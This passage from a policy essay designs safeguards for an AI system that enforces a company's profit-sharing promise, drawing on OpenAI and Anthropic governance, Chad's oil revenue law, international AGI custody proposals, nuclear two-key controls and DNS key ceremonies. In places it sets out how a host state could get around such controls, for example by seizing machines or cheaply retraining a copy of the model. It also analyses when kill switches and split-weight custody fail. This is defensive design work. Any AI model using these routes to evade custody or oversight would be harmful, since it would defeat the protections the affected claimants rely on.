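Their legal power to do so was hardly in doubt. But Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that the dismissal had put at risk. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

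The directors had also depended on Altman for information, and a board can hardly enforce a promise when the person who made it controls what the board is told. Fortune (2026) reports that former directors testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had misled them. A federal jury decided the case against Musk in May 2026.

The episode applies only partly to the enforcer. OpenAI's staff could overrule the board because the company was worth little without them. An enforcer that pays out a fifth of profits doesn't need 700 people, but it does need a host and a bank, which could put similar pressure on its key holders.

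In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the stockholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the change took effect, so if the foundation overruled the company's board, its members would mostly be overruling themselves. The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions to the change, including that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. Those two officials are the most independent part of the arrangement because OpenAI appoints neither of them.

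Public benefit status by itself gives claimants little legal protection. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue directors for balancing profit and public benefit badly, and the courts give directors wide discretion. In a listed company, a stake worth $2 million is enough to sue, so a claimant country could buy enough shares to bring a case, but it would probably lose.

### Anthropic's trust

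Anthropic, another AI developer, has a body that comes closer to an independent key holder. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements to keep them from having a financial interest in the company. The trustees elect their own successors. They hold a single special share, Class T, which has no economic value but lets them elect most of the company's directors.

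Anthropic went public in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). For the listing, it created another special share, Class F, held by a company that its seven co-founders own. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives this share 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. A majority of the founders decides how to vote it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so four people can carry a shareholder vote.

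The board has seven seats, and press accounts differ on how many the trust controls. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) says the trust controls four. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a machine-edited version of other outlets' reporting, the trust elects three directors, the other shareholders elect three, and the trust nominates the seventh. Appointing or removing the seventh director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president, sits on that committee.

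If the more detailed account is right, one director would decide a contested vote. Suppose Anthropic had promised to share its profits and the founders wanted the board to approve a cut to the promised share. If their three directors voted for it and the trust's three voted against, the seventh would decide. The trust could not replace that director without the committee's consent.

The trust can also lose influence by doing nothing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of its four seats was still empty in early October after a director resigned in May. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

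The trust's lawyers described its original terms in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that nobody outside could tell how large that supermajority was. In October 2026, loops found that the trust agreement was still unpublished, and noted that the company's charter itself gave shareholders no way to override the trust.

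NPR reports that, since the listing, dissolving the trust has required the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of the voting shareholders. How much protection the founders' unanimity adds depends on how independently they decide. If each had an independent 20% chance of wanting the trust gone in some dispute, all seven would want that about once in 78,000 disputes. But they left OpenAI together and have stayed together since. If they always agreed, the chance would be 20%.

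The shareholder vote would add nothing if the founders' 50.1% counted towards it. Two readers of the new rules think the founders would need the employees to overrule the trust. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the two groups together can do so. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that they could ally to "neutralize" the trustees' control in a dispute over whether a model was safe to release.

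Both groups have a lot of money at stake. Each founder holds more than $20 billion of stock, and NPR puts the holdings of the 5,300 employees at about $232 billion, or $44 million each on average. A decision that cut the share price by 10% would cost the average employee more than $4 million. Charitable pledges weaken the motive to protect the share price. The founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, and thezvi explains that employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to give away.

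Investors have the opposite complaint. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, criticise OpenAI and Anthropic for letting self-appointed people decide how much profit to sacrifice for the mission. The title refers to the ice-cream maker whose independent board fought its corporate owner for years. Both complaints can be true at Anthropic, because the trustees can override public shareholders, and the founders and employees can override the trustees.

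Among the nine key holders, a body like this shouldn't count as neutral if the promisor's founders can dissolve it. If the company's trust held one of the neutral seats, the company could dissolve the trust, take over the seat, and then need only two outsiders for a quorum instead of three.

### A constitution that its author can rewrite

Anthropic also writes the rules for its AI models, and trains its model Claude on a document it calls a constitution. Soon after a revised version came out in January 2026, the political economist Andy Hall criticised it in Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026). He calls the document thoughtful, and notes that it tells Claude to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, including by Anthropic. But Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and "can rewrite it tomorrow". The company could also retrain Claude to believe that whatever Anthropic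 does is ethical.

Hall compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great, whose tolerance lasted only as long as he did because no institution bound his successors. An enforcer would have the same weakness if the promisor kept the right to edit its instructions. As a first step, Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven members with a contractual right to see safety evaluations and internal deliberations. The board could delay any release by 90 days, on its own vote or after a petition by employees. The same delay applied to the enforcer would protect about one quarterly payment, or $5 billion.

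One objection to Hall's proposal is that a developer has to be able to correct a faulty constitution quickly, for the same reason that the enforcer has to be repairable. The proposal partly meets this objection, because the board could delay a release but not rewrite anything. It leaves open who would appoint and pay the board's members, and Anthropic would still have to sign the contract.

Anthropic has since taken some steps towards outside access. In September, Dario Amodei supported placing independent evaluators inside Anthropic and other AI companies. One such evaluator, the non-profit METR, has already published the unwelcome finding that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Evaluators can publish such findings, which was Hall's minimum for an outside board, but they cannot delay a release.

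President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, so a company could later abolish its committee without breaking the law. The law professors Fan and Nguyen instead propose amending corporate law to require a safety committee on the boards of AI start-ups. Directors could not abolish that committee, although the company would presumably still choose its members.

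### Chad's oil money

Chad combined a statute, a board and an outside lender. It is a poor, landlocked country in central Africa, and it needed a pipeline of about 1,070 kilometres through Cameroon to export the oil in its south. ExxonMobil and its partners would pay most of the roughly $4 billion cost, but they wanted the World Bank involved, partly as protection against a government that might later break its contract. The Bank feared that the revenue would go on weapons and patronage, so it first asked Chad for a promise about how the money would be spent.

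A 1999 law divided the royalties and dividends. It put 10% into a savings fund for future generations and 72% into priorities such as health, education and rural development. The oil-producing region got 4.5%, and the remaining 13.5% went to the general budget. The Bank approved its loans in June 2000, including about $40 million to Chad itself, and oil began to flow in 2003. The oil companies paid the royalties into an account at Citibank in London, and loan repayments to the Bank came out of that account first.

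The law also set up an oversight college of nine members. Four represented non-governmental organisations, trade unions, human rights groups and religious bodies, and five came from parliament, the supreme court, the treasury and the central bank. The government needed the college's approval to spend the oil money. The college turned down some requests and exposed overpriced contracts, though it had few staff and relied on the government for its budget.

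From the start, the law didn't cover taxes on the oil companies or the $25 million bonus they paid the government on signing. Chad spent about $4 million of that bonus on arms.

In December 2005, President Idriss Déby's government, facing a rebellion and short of cash, had parliament amend the law. The amendment abolished the savings fund, added security to the list of priorities, and roughly doubled the general budget's share. The college still had to approve spending, but it now had to accept military spending as a priority.

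The World Bank responded within days. On 6 January 2006 it suspended new lending and about $124 million in payments on existing loans, which also froze the London account. In April, as rebels attacked the capital, the government threatened to shut down the oil fields. An interim deal followed within weeks, and in July Chad agreed to spend 70% of its budget on programmes to reduce poverty, but it did not restore the savings fund. The Bank later concluded that Chad wasn't keeping this agreement either. In September 2008 Chad repaid the remaining $65.7 million early, and the Bank withdrew from the project.

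The college's nine members could not bind the government because their consent was required only for spending under the law. Changing the law took only a majority in parliament, which Déby's party controlled, so the government did not have to bribe or remove any member of the college.

The Bank's own hold on Chad was a loan of fixed size, while the value of breaking the promise rose with the price of oil. By 2008 Chad was earning more than $1 billion a year from oil, so it could repay the loan with less than a month's revenue. A larger loan would have kept the Bank's hold in place for longer, but Chad could have repaid that too once it was rich enough.

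The London account worked most like a key, because a vote in Chad's parliament could not unfreeze it. If Citibank had also been instructed to divide the money by the 1999 percentages, and to change those percentages only with the consent of the college and the Bank, the savings fund would have kept receiving its tenth, although Déby could still have shut the wells.

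## Place the enforcer under several countries

Chad's parliament could not unfreeze the account in London because its laws had no force there. The enforcer could have the same protection if several countries each kept something it needs, such as a key share, a data centre or a bank account. No single government could then change all of these by passing a law. But each host government would have powers over machines on its own territory that no bank or board has.

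Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the most detailed plan for custody by several countries, though it covers something much larger than a payment system. It describes how a group of governments could build artificial general intelligence together and share some of the proceeds with countries outside the group. The author calls the note work in progress and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and says in a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, that they have become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable. But the note gives voting shares and thresholds, so a reader can work out who could break the promise to share.

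### Six of nine governments

The project would have nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights of its AI models, give each founder a part, and require two thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could decrypt them. A footnote suggests Shamir's method. This is the 6-of-9 rule with governments as the key holders.

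Any six of the nine founders could decrypt the weights, and any four could block decryption. The United States would need five partners, while six of the other eight could decrypt the weights without it. It belongs to 56 of the 84 possible groups of six. The Five Eyes are one short of a quorum, so the four chip countries could stop them only if all four refused. If each had an independent 20% chance of giving in to a joint request from the Five Eyes, there would be a 59% chance that at least one would give in.

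This rule protects the weights only in storage. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, so once the founders had approved decryption to launch a model, the United States could copy the weights without further approval.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way to keep the weights apart even while the model runs. It lets people who don't trust one another train a model together and sell access to it, without any of them being able to take the whole model. The system cuts the model into stages. Each participant holds the weights of one stage, computes on the output of the stage before, and passes the result on. The weights also keep changing in a way that leaves the model's answers the same, so stages copied at different times don't fit together. To steal the model, participants would have to pool copies of all the stages from the same moment.

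If nine countries each held one of nine stages, all nine would have to collude to steal the enforcer, but any one of them could stop it by leaving. With three stages, each held by three countries, it would take three countries to stop the enforcer but only three to steal it. As long as each country holds one stage and the copies are spread evenly, the number needed to steal times the number needed to stop is always nine. Joint custody is harder for a running model than for stored weights. The 6-of-9 rule for stored weights does better than the three-stage split on both counts, because it takes six countries to open the weights and four to block.

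### Who can reach two thirds of the votes

Ordinary decisions in Forethought's proposed project need a simple majority of votes, and countries vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. All countries in good standing would share 10%. Good standing mainly means not having trained very large models without permission. The remaining 23% would be for sale to countries and companies, but companies would get no votes. The United States could therefore decide most matters alone, which the proposal allows in order to get it to join.

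Major decisions include changing the principles that guide the AI's behaviour, releasing the weights, and amending the treaty. In the main proposal, these need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. The draft treaty in the appendix includes only the vote requirement. The note doesn't specify whose equity counts, so it is unclear whether the United States could reach two thirds of the votes alone. The arithmetic below uses the note's figures.

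| Whose equity counts | Total votes | United States' share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, with countries buying all the equity on sale | 100 | 52% |
| The founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% |
| The founders only | 67 | 77.6% |

Under the middle count, the United States passes two thirds by less than one percentage point. It would no longer have a two-thirds majority on its own once other countries bought more than one of the 23 points on sale. Under the bottom count, they would have to buy more than 11 points to end that majority. The bottom count may be the right one at the start, because the draft lists influence over decisions among the benefits reserved for members. Since the equity would go on sale in stages, the United States would probably be strongest in the first years, when the countries would be writing most of the rules.

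Requiring the agreement of six founders removes the problem, and the draft may have left this requirement out by mistake. If the signed treaty also lacked it, one country could amend the treaty, including the clause that gives a tenth of the equity to countries in good standing. The United States can block any major decision however the votes are counted, because everyone else together never holds more than 48 of the 100 votes.

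Forethought's model for the project is Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its allies set up a global satellite network in the 1960s. Intelsat had a sturdier rule. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus 12.5% from other members. A rule of this kind doesn't depend on how large the biggest member's share is. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after sixty days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the United States could then act without European support only if all three agreed.

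Intelsat's 1964 agreements were temporary, and the permanent ones of 1973 capped the American share at 40%. Forethought's draft is also temporary, and calls for permanent arrangements by 2045 or within five years of developing artificial general intelligence, whichever comes sooner. Renegotiation helped Intelsat's weaker members because the United States wanted their goodwill in the Cold War and needed ground stations on their soil. A country that already had artificial general intelligence might need its partners much less, and could then use the scheduled talks to negotiate its way out of its commitments.

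### A switch that anyone can press

The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. The switches are meant to protect against the United States taking full control once the project succeeds. The note omits the important detail of whether one leader could act alone.

For the table, each founder has a 1% chance a year of pressing the switch for a bad reason, such as a trade dispute, a hacked device or an unstable leader. If the United States seizes the data centres, each of the other eight founders has either a 50% or a 20% chance of being willing to respond. The founders decide independently.

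| Founders needed to use the switch | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance of a response to seizure (50% willing) | Chance of a response to seizure (20% willing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | 99.6% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.34% | 96% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 86% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.0001% | 64% | 6% |

A switch that any one founder can press is the strongest deterrent, but over twenty years it has an 84% chance of a wrongful shutdown. Requiring two or three founders (about 30%) to act together removes nearly all of that risk. It also prevents a friendly majority from protecting the offender by abstaining. If partners are timid, though, a threshold of three would deter hardly anyone.

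The switch has a worse defect when applied to the enforcer. Forethought's threat works because whoever seizes an advanced AI wants to use it, and would lose it if the switch were pressed. A company that wants to stop paying would be glad to see the enforcer destroyed. If the switch covered the enforcer's machines, the company would need to persuade only one government, perhaps its own, to press it.

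A switch would protect the claimants better if it turned off the machines that earn the company's money. In the company's example, breaking the promise raises its income from $80 billion to $95 billion a year. If shutting down its data centres would reduce that income to nothing, a 16% chance of a shutdown is enough to make breaking the promise unprofitable on average. Once the promise is broken, the claimants have already lost their payments, so they have less reason not to use the switch, although they would also lose whatever AI services they rely on. But whoever holds such a switch can demand half the profits instead of a fifth.

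The newsletter version offers a milder variant, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, who also co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. If the United States owned half and the other eight founders split the rest equally, a panic by one of the eight would destroy at most 6.25% of the project's capacity, and copies of the enforcer elsewhere would keep paying. The other founders' threat to destroy their chips would also be weaker, because the United States would keep its own half.

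*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises a similar threat in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts and plans for AI. In the scenario, the United States and China can each destroy the other's AI chips, but doing so would also destroy their own. The critic objects that a country could use this power for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. For example, China might gain an advantage by triggering the destruction if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's. The scenario also has no procedure for settling disputes before a country takes that step. The critic adds that radar stations can detect a nuclear launch, while the evidence of a dangerous AI project would come from a panel of experts who disagree. One of the scenario's writers replied that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present, and invited better proposals.

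The missing alarm matters less when the promise is to pay money, because a missed payment is easy to notice. Countries could agree that nobody may use the switch until a payment is, for example, sixty days late and a court outside the host country has confirmed the delay.

These switches don't yet exist in a form that a hostile host couldn't disable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals all depend on mechanisms, including enforcement built into hardware, that are not yet good enough for governments to rely on. Shutting off a data centre is simpler, and Scher and Thiergart think outsiders could confirm the shutdown by monitoring the site's power draw and perhaps its heat. But the claimants want to know that the enforcer is still on and still the right one, and they can't learn from a power meter which program is running.

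### What a host state can do

A government that decides to help the company break its commitment has police, courts and as much time as it needs. The keys limit what the government gains by entering the building, but they can't stop it from entering.

The host government can seize the machines. Under the two-of-three rule for hosts, the bank can keep paying if the other two copies are abroad. If the host has the only copy, the payments stop even if the other eight governments object.

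The host country can also detain people. If the nine key holders each post an employee with a signing device to the same data centre, the host's police can reach all nine devices in an afternoon. At most three devices can safely be in any one country, because four could block every repair and six could approve a breach. A government could also pressure an employee abroad through parents at home. Holders could keep their devices in embassies, which the host's police may not lawfully enter, but that protection failed in 1979, when Iran's leaders backed the students who had seized the American embassy in Tehran.

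The host can retrain a copy of the model with little compute. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token of training text. For a model with 70 billion weights and 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, that is about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one server with eight high-end chips could perform in less than an hour. The altered copy would fail the signature check on the enforcer's own machines, but the host could run it on a machine that doesn't check. That alone achieves little, because the bank pays on the enforcer's signature, not the model's output. The host also needs the payment key or control of the bank, and if it controls both the machines and the bank, it doesn't need a copy.

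Designers can therefore do more by dividing control among countries than by adding key holders. The machines, the payment key and the bank should be under different governments, none of them the company's own. Gekker and colleagues think sealed modules that store a model's weights could one day help countries make commitments to one another about who runs the model and who may use it, but they don't consider such hardware a complete solution.

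Moving the money abroad gives power to the country that holds it. In 2022 the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, most of it in Belgium. The claimants might approve of that decision and still not want their own payments to depend on Belgium's foreign policy. Using two or three banks in countries that rarely agree would reduce the risk.

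The company's own government could order it to keep all its revenue at home, and foreign keyholders could not recover it. But if half of the $100 billion in profits came from customers abroad, banks in those customers' countries could collect the payments and set aside the $20 billion before sending on the rest. To stop them, the government would have to forbid the company to sell abroad, giving up $50 billion to save $20 billion. The protection would weaken as more of the profits came from home.

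### Missiles with two keys

Governments have shared control of dangerous weapons before. In 1958 the United States agreed to station sixty Thor nuclear missiles in Britain. British crews operated the missiles, and American officers kept custody of the warheads. A launch needed a British officer's key to fire the missile and an American officer's key to arm the warhead.

Each country could prevent a launch of the nuclear missiles by doing nothing, and neither could force the other to take part. But neither could stop the other from using other weapons, and both had their own bombers. As the host, Britain could also have asked the Americans to remove the missiles.

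With other allies, the American half of the arrangement was sometimes one soldier. In 1960 members of a congressional committee visiting Europe found allied aircraft standing ready with American nuclear bombs and very few Americans guarding them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. The locks keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code, which only the Americans held. Some later versions disabled the weapon after several wrong attempts. An ally's soldiers who overpowered the guard would have had a bomb they couldn't set off. They could still have kept it, taken it apart for its materials, or looked for a way around the lock, so the lock mainly gave someone time to recover the weapon.

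When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine was left hosting about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads whose codes Moscow controlled. Ukraine could not fire them, though with enough time and money it could probably have replaced the controls. In 1994 it agreed to give up the warheads, and Russia, the United States and Britain gave written assurances that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. The warheads had given Ukraine bargaining power, and once they were gone, nothing enforced the promise it had received in return.

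A host country can disrupt the base where a weapon is kept even if it can't use the weapon. After an attempted coup in July 2016, the Turkish authorities cut outside power to Incirlik air base for about a week and arrested its Turkish commander. The United States was believed to be storing around fifty nuclear bombs there. The locks protected the bombs from misuse, and the base ran on generators. An enforcer at such a base would have needed enough fuel to last until the next quarterly payment.

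Requiring two keys works for a weapon because both sides can accept its never being fired, but a claimant cannot accept an enforcer that never pays. As with any rule that requires consent for payments, each keyholder could renege by withholding its key. Stored copies of the enforcer can be protected like a bomb with a coded lock, since a thief cannot use them without the code. The code no longer protects an enforcer once it is running, because whoever holds the building then holds a working device.

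### Treaty bodies with and without vetoes

Two drafts connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have opposite rules for who should control a shared authority. MIRI campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. Neither draft is about sharing wealth, but either voting rule could govern an enforcer.

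*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts an executive council in charge, made up initially of the United States and China. The council acts by consensus and can invite other countries to debates. Each of the two countries can also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement reflects where power lies and that fewer members can adapt it faster.

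For an enforcer, this is a 2-of-2 rule, so both governments must approve any change. If each had an independent 20% chance of agreeing to cut the claimants' share, the cut would go through 4% of the time, but either could also block any repair. Their decisions wouldn't be independent if both hosted AI companies that had promised money to other countries, because both would gain from paying less. They might agree on that even if their rivalry stops them from agreeing on most things.

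*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, spreads power much more widely. It gives every country that joins one vote in a general conference, which elects ten of the fifteen members of an executive council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other seats, but have no veto. Most council decisions need a majority, while appointing the chief inspector or exempting an AI project from the limits needs two thirds.

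The council has a quorum when ten members attend. The draft lets a majority of those present and voting approve technical changes, so six of the fifteen members would be enough if only ten attended. Six absentees could also prevent a meeting. If the council controlled the enforcer, any vote on the promise should count absent members as refusing, as the 6-of-9 rule does.

Both drafts would give inspectors regular access to the data centres that hold large numbers of AI chips. That would make it harder for a company to divert its business to a hidden second system and would place foreign witnesses close to the enforcer. Inspections would not catch the retraining of a copy, because the drafts leave training runs below 10²² operations unsupervised, and the run in the earlier example used about a 2,400th of that.

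Inspection helps claimants only if they learn the results. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body shares information about declared training runs with the United States and China. Under the book's draft, the agency keeps this information to itself unless it finds a violation, in which case it informs every country in the treaty.

### Claimants outside the club

None of the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal is poor, and the author concedes that the membership is unjust to most of the world's population. Countries outside the group would hold no key share and could not press the switch. Their protection would be the tenth of the equity reserved for countries in good standing. Half of that tenth would be divided equally among those countries and half by population.

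If the project earned $100 billion a year and 180 countries with 7 billion people qualified, the countries would split $5 billion equally, getting about $28 million each, and another $5 billion by population, getting about 71 cents per person. In total, a country of one million people would receive about $28 per person, and a country of fifty million about $1.27. If the project earned fifty times as much, the larger country would receive more than $60 per person, which could matter a lot if it were poor.

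The founders would also decide which countries are in good standing, so the easiest way for them to stop paying a country would be to rule that it isn't. The conditions include not having launched cyberattacks or "other aggressive action" against members, and the members would judge what counts as aggression. An enforcer could follow its instructions perfectly and still pay nothing to a country the founders had excluded. The treaty could prevent this by having a court outside the founding countries decide such cases, and by requiring the enforcer to hold a suspended country's money until the court rules.

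Claimants could also ask for key shares. If outside countries received five seats alongside the nine founders, a two-thirds rule would require ten of fourteen. The founders would be one short, and the five could block any change to the promise if they stayed together. With only four outside seats, the threshold would be nine of thirteen, which the founders could meet alone. The founders would have little reason to offer the fifth seat unless they needed something from those countries, such as minerals, sites for data centres, or a promise not to build rival systems.

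Forethought hopes that the benefits will persuade outsiders to cooperate, but access to chips is also a source of pressure. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement under which countries that accept oversight keep their access to advanced AI chips. A similar agreement could make chip sales depend on paying the claimants. A host that reneged would lose its supply until it complied, provided the supplier countries were willing to give up the sales and the host could not yet make its own chips.

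Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely less on consent in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect rival powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. They think jointly held off-switches would make this standoff more stable, because countries could stop a project together without attacking it. A poor claimant country lacks the army and hackers to make such threats, so it would gain from a joint switch only if it had a vote on using it.

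Their proposal for automation inside a country is more useful to claimants. Since a government that shares wealth can later withhold it, they propose giving every citizen a unique key to a portion of the country's AI computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease to others. The keys would give citizens leverage like that of workers who can withhold their labour. To end the arrangement, a government would have to take working machines away from millions of people instead of just failing to send a payment.

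A treaty could extend the idea to claimant countries by giving them keys to a fifth of the company's chips instead of a fifth of its profits. They could lease the chips back to the company and turn them off if it stopped paying rent. The chips would still be in a host country, so the locks would have to withstand any attempt by the host to break them. If the company's total computing power doubled every year and the claimants got no keys to the new chips, their share would fall from a fifth to 2.5% in three years. To keep it at a fifth, the company would have to hand over keys to a fifth of each new batch, and it could stop at any time.

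## Approve a change: what signers can check and how long others have to object

The nine key holders, whether banks, boards or governments, will sometimes have good reason to change the enforcer. Suppose the company merges with a rival, and its engineers propose version 5, with a longer definition of profit and new weights trained to apply it. The holders need a way to check whether version 5 is what the engineers say it is, and the claimants need time to respond if it isn't.

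| Step | Day | What happens | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 1 | The engineers freeze the files, number the version and state what it changes | Holders signing different files |
| Publication | 1 | Holders and claimants receive the new text and a fingerprint of every file | Changes made in secret |
| Independent tests | 1–30 | Testers compare version 5 with version 4 | Effects the engineers missed or hid |
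| Waiting period | 31–60 | The machine refuses to install version 5 | A corrupt quorum acting before anyone can respond |
| Signing | 61 | Each holder checks the fingerprint and signs | A substituted file |
| Installation | 61 | The machine checks the signatures, version number and dates | Old or unapproved versions |
| Public record | 61 | The holders publish signatures, test reports and logs | Later denials |

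A fingerprint here is a short number computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

### The internet's root-key ceremonies

The best working model of such a procedure is the one for using the root key of the Domain Name System, which turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Digital signatures protect the system's answers against forgery, and they all trace back to this one key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps the key in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, inside devices that never connect to a network. Four times a year, people meet at one of the two sites to use it.

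The root key signs shorter-lived keys, which the company Verisign uses for everyday signing. According to CircleID (2023), Verisign prepares a file of the next quarter's keys a month or two before each ceremony. At the ceremony, a Verisign representative reads the file's fingerprint aloud as a list of words so the others can compare it with the one on the screen.

IANA is the part of ICANN that runs the key ceremonies, and its *Key Ceremony Roles* requires at least thirteen people at each one. Most are staff, including one who records every departure from the script. The others are an outside auditor, the Verisign representative and three officers from the internet community. Each site has seven officers, and using the key requires the smart cards of three of them. The organisers try to have four present in case one cannot complete the task. The fourteen current officers come from thirteen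 countries, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* excludes anyone directly affiliated with ICANN or Verisign. Another seven people hold shares for recovering the key from a backup, which requires five of them.

The officers never touch the root key. They witness the procedure and unlock boxes while ICANN's staff do the signing, as one officer explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). Each box also needs a guard key that a staff member holds, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024). A ceremony therefore needs both the staff and three officers. Five officers could stop the ceremonies at one site by refusing to take part, but stopping them at both sites would take ten.

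The public can check much of what happens at a key ceremony. After the ceremony of 12 November 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* published the script, a copy annotated during the event, footage from three cameras, the computer logs, and the signing computer's operating system with its fingerprint. The people in the room still have to prevent cheating, but this record makes it easier to prove.

In February 2020 a safe lock failed the day before a ceremony, and a locksmith spent two days drilling through it (APNIC, *Drilling for the KSK*, 2020). The pandemic then made travel impossible. Without another ceremony, the existing signatures would have run out and checks on signed names would have started failing in July, according to Domain Incite (2020).

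ICANN's board approved an exception. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reported that four officers sent their box keys to the staff, who stood in for them in April. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of three, in case nobody could travel later. The exception was probably right, since ICANN had little to gain from misusing the key and a missed ceremony would have caused failures around the world. But the staff had the officers' keys as well as their own during that ceremony, so the three-officer rule no longer restrained them. The enforcer's holders should never hand over their keys like this for a company that could gain $15 billion a year from a breach. They can avoid it by signing on their own devices at home.

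### A waiting period that nobody can waive

ICANN recently replaced the root key for only the second time. It published the new key on 11 January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it on 22 March, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

Resolvers are the computers that look up addresses for users. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) explains that a resolver that updates automatically must see a new root key for at least 30 days before trusting it. If a thief stole the current key and used it to introduce a successor, ICANN would have those 30 days to notice and revoke the stolen key. ICANN cannot waive the delay, because each resolver counts the days itself.

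By July 2026, ICANN reported, more than 95% of the resolvers that send it data had adopted the new key. Four days after the switch, it announced that the change had gone to plan, although it was still assessing reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. The German newsletter Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found a few small failures. One administrator's older servers could no longer look up signed domains, and email piled up. Another user had a router whose software recognised only the old key. The 21 months' notice had not helped people who weren't paying attention, so the claimants need someone whose job is to read every proposal.

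The published logs of the November ceremony also include one set of signatures for moving ahead with the key change, one for extending its current phase, and others for backing out. On the day they approve version 5, the enforcer's holders could likewise sign an order to restore version 4, so that nobody can later refuse to bring it back. The company could also use such an order to undo an honest repair, so the order should expire after a few payments.

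### Checks at installation

Software publishers face a similar problem when they send updates to machines they don't control. The Update Framework, an open specification that grew out of research published in 2010, lets a publisher require several signatures on each update. A machine installs a file only if enough of the listed signers have approved its name, length and fingerprint. The signed statements also carry version numbers and expiry dates, which would protect the enforcer from a host that supplies old updates or withholds new ones.

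Suppose version 3 had a loophole that missed a subsidiary's earnings. Version 3 would still carry six valid signatures, so the host could reinstall it without asking anyone. To prevent this, the framework has each machine reject any version number lower than the one it already has. An order to restore version 4 would therefore have to be issued as version 6, with version 4's contents.

The host could also hide a new version from the machine to keep a known loophole open. To counter this, the framework has the publisher frequently re-sign a short-lived statement that identifies the latest version. If fresh statements stop arriving, the machine can detect that its information is out of date. The enforcer should then alert the claimants and keep paying, because otherwise the host could end the payments by disconnecting the machine.

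Expiry dates and waiting periods depend on the machine's clock, which the host may be able to set forward. The machine should therefore take the date from several outside services that sign their answers.

### Honest signatures on the wrong thing

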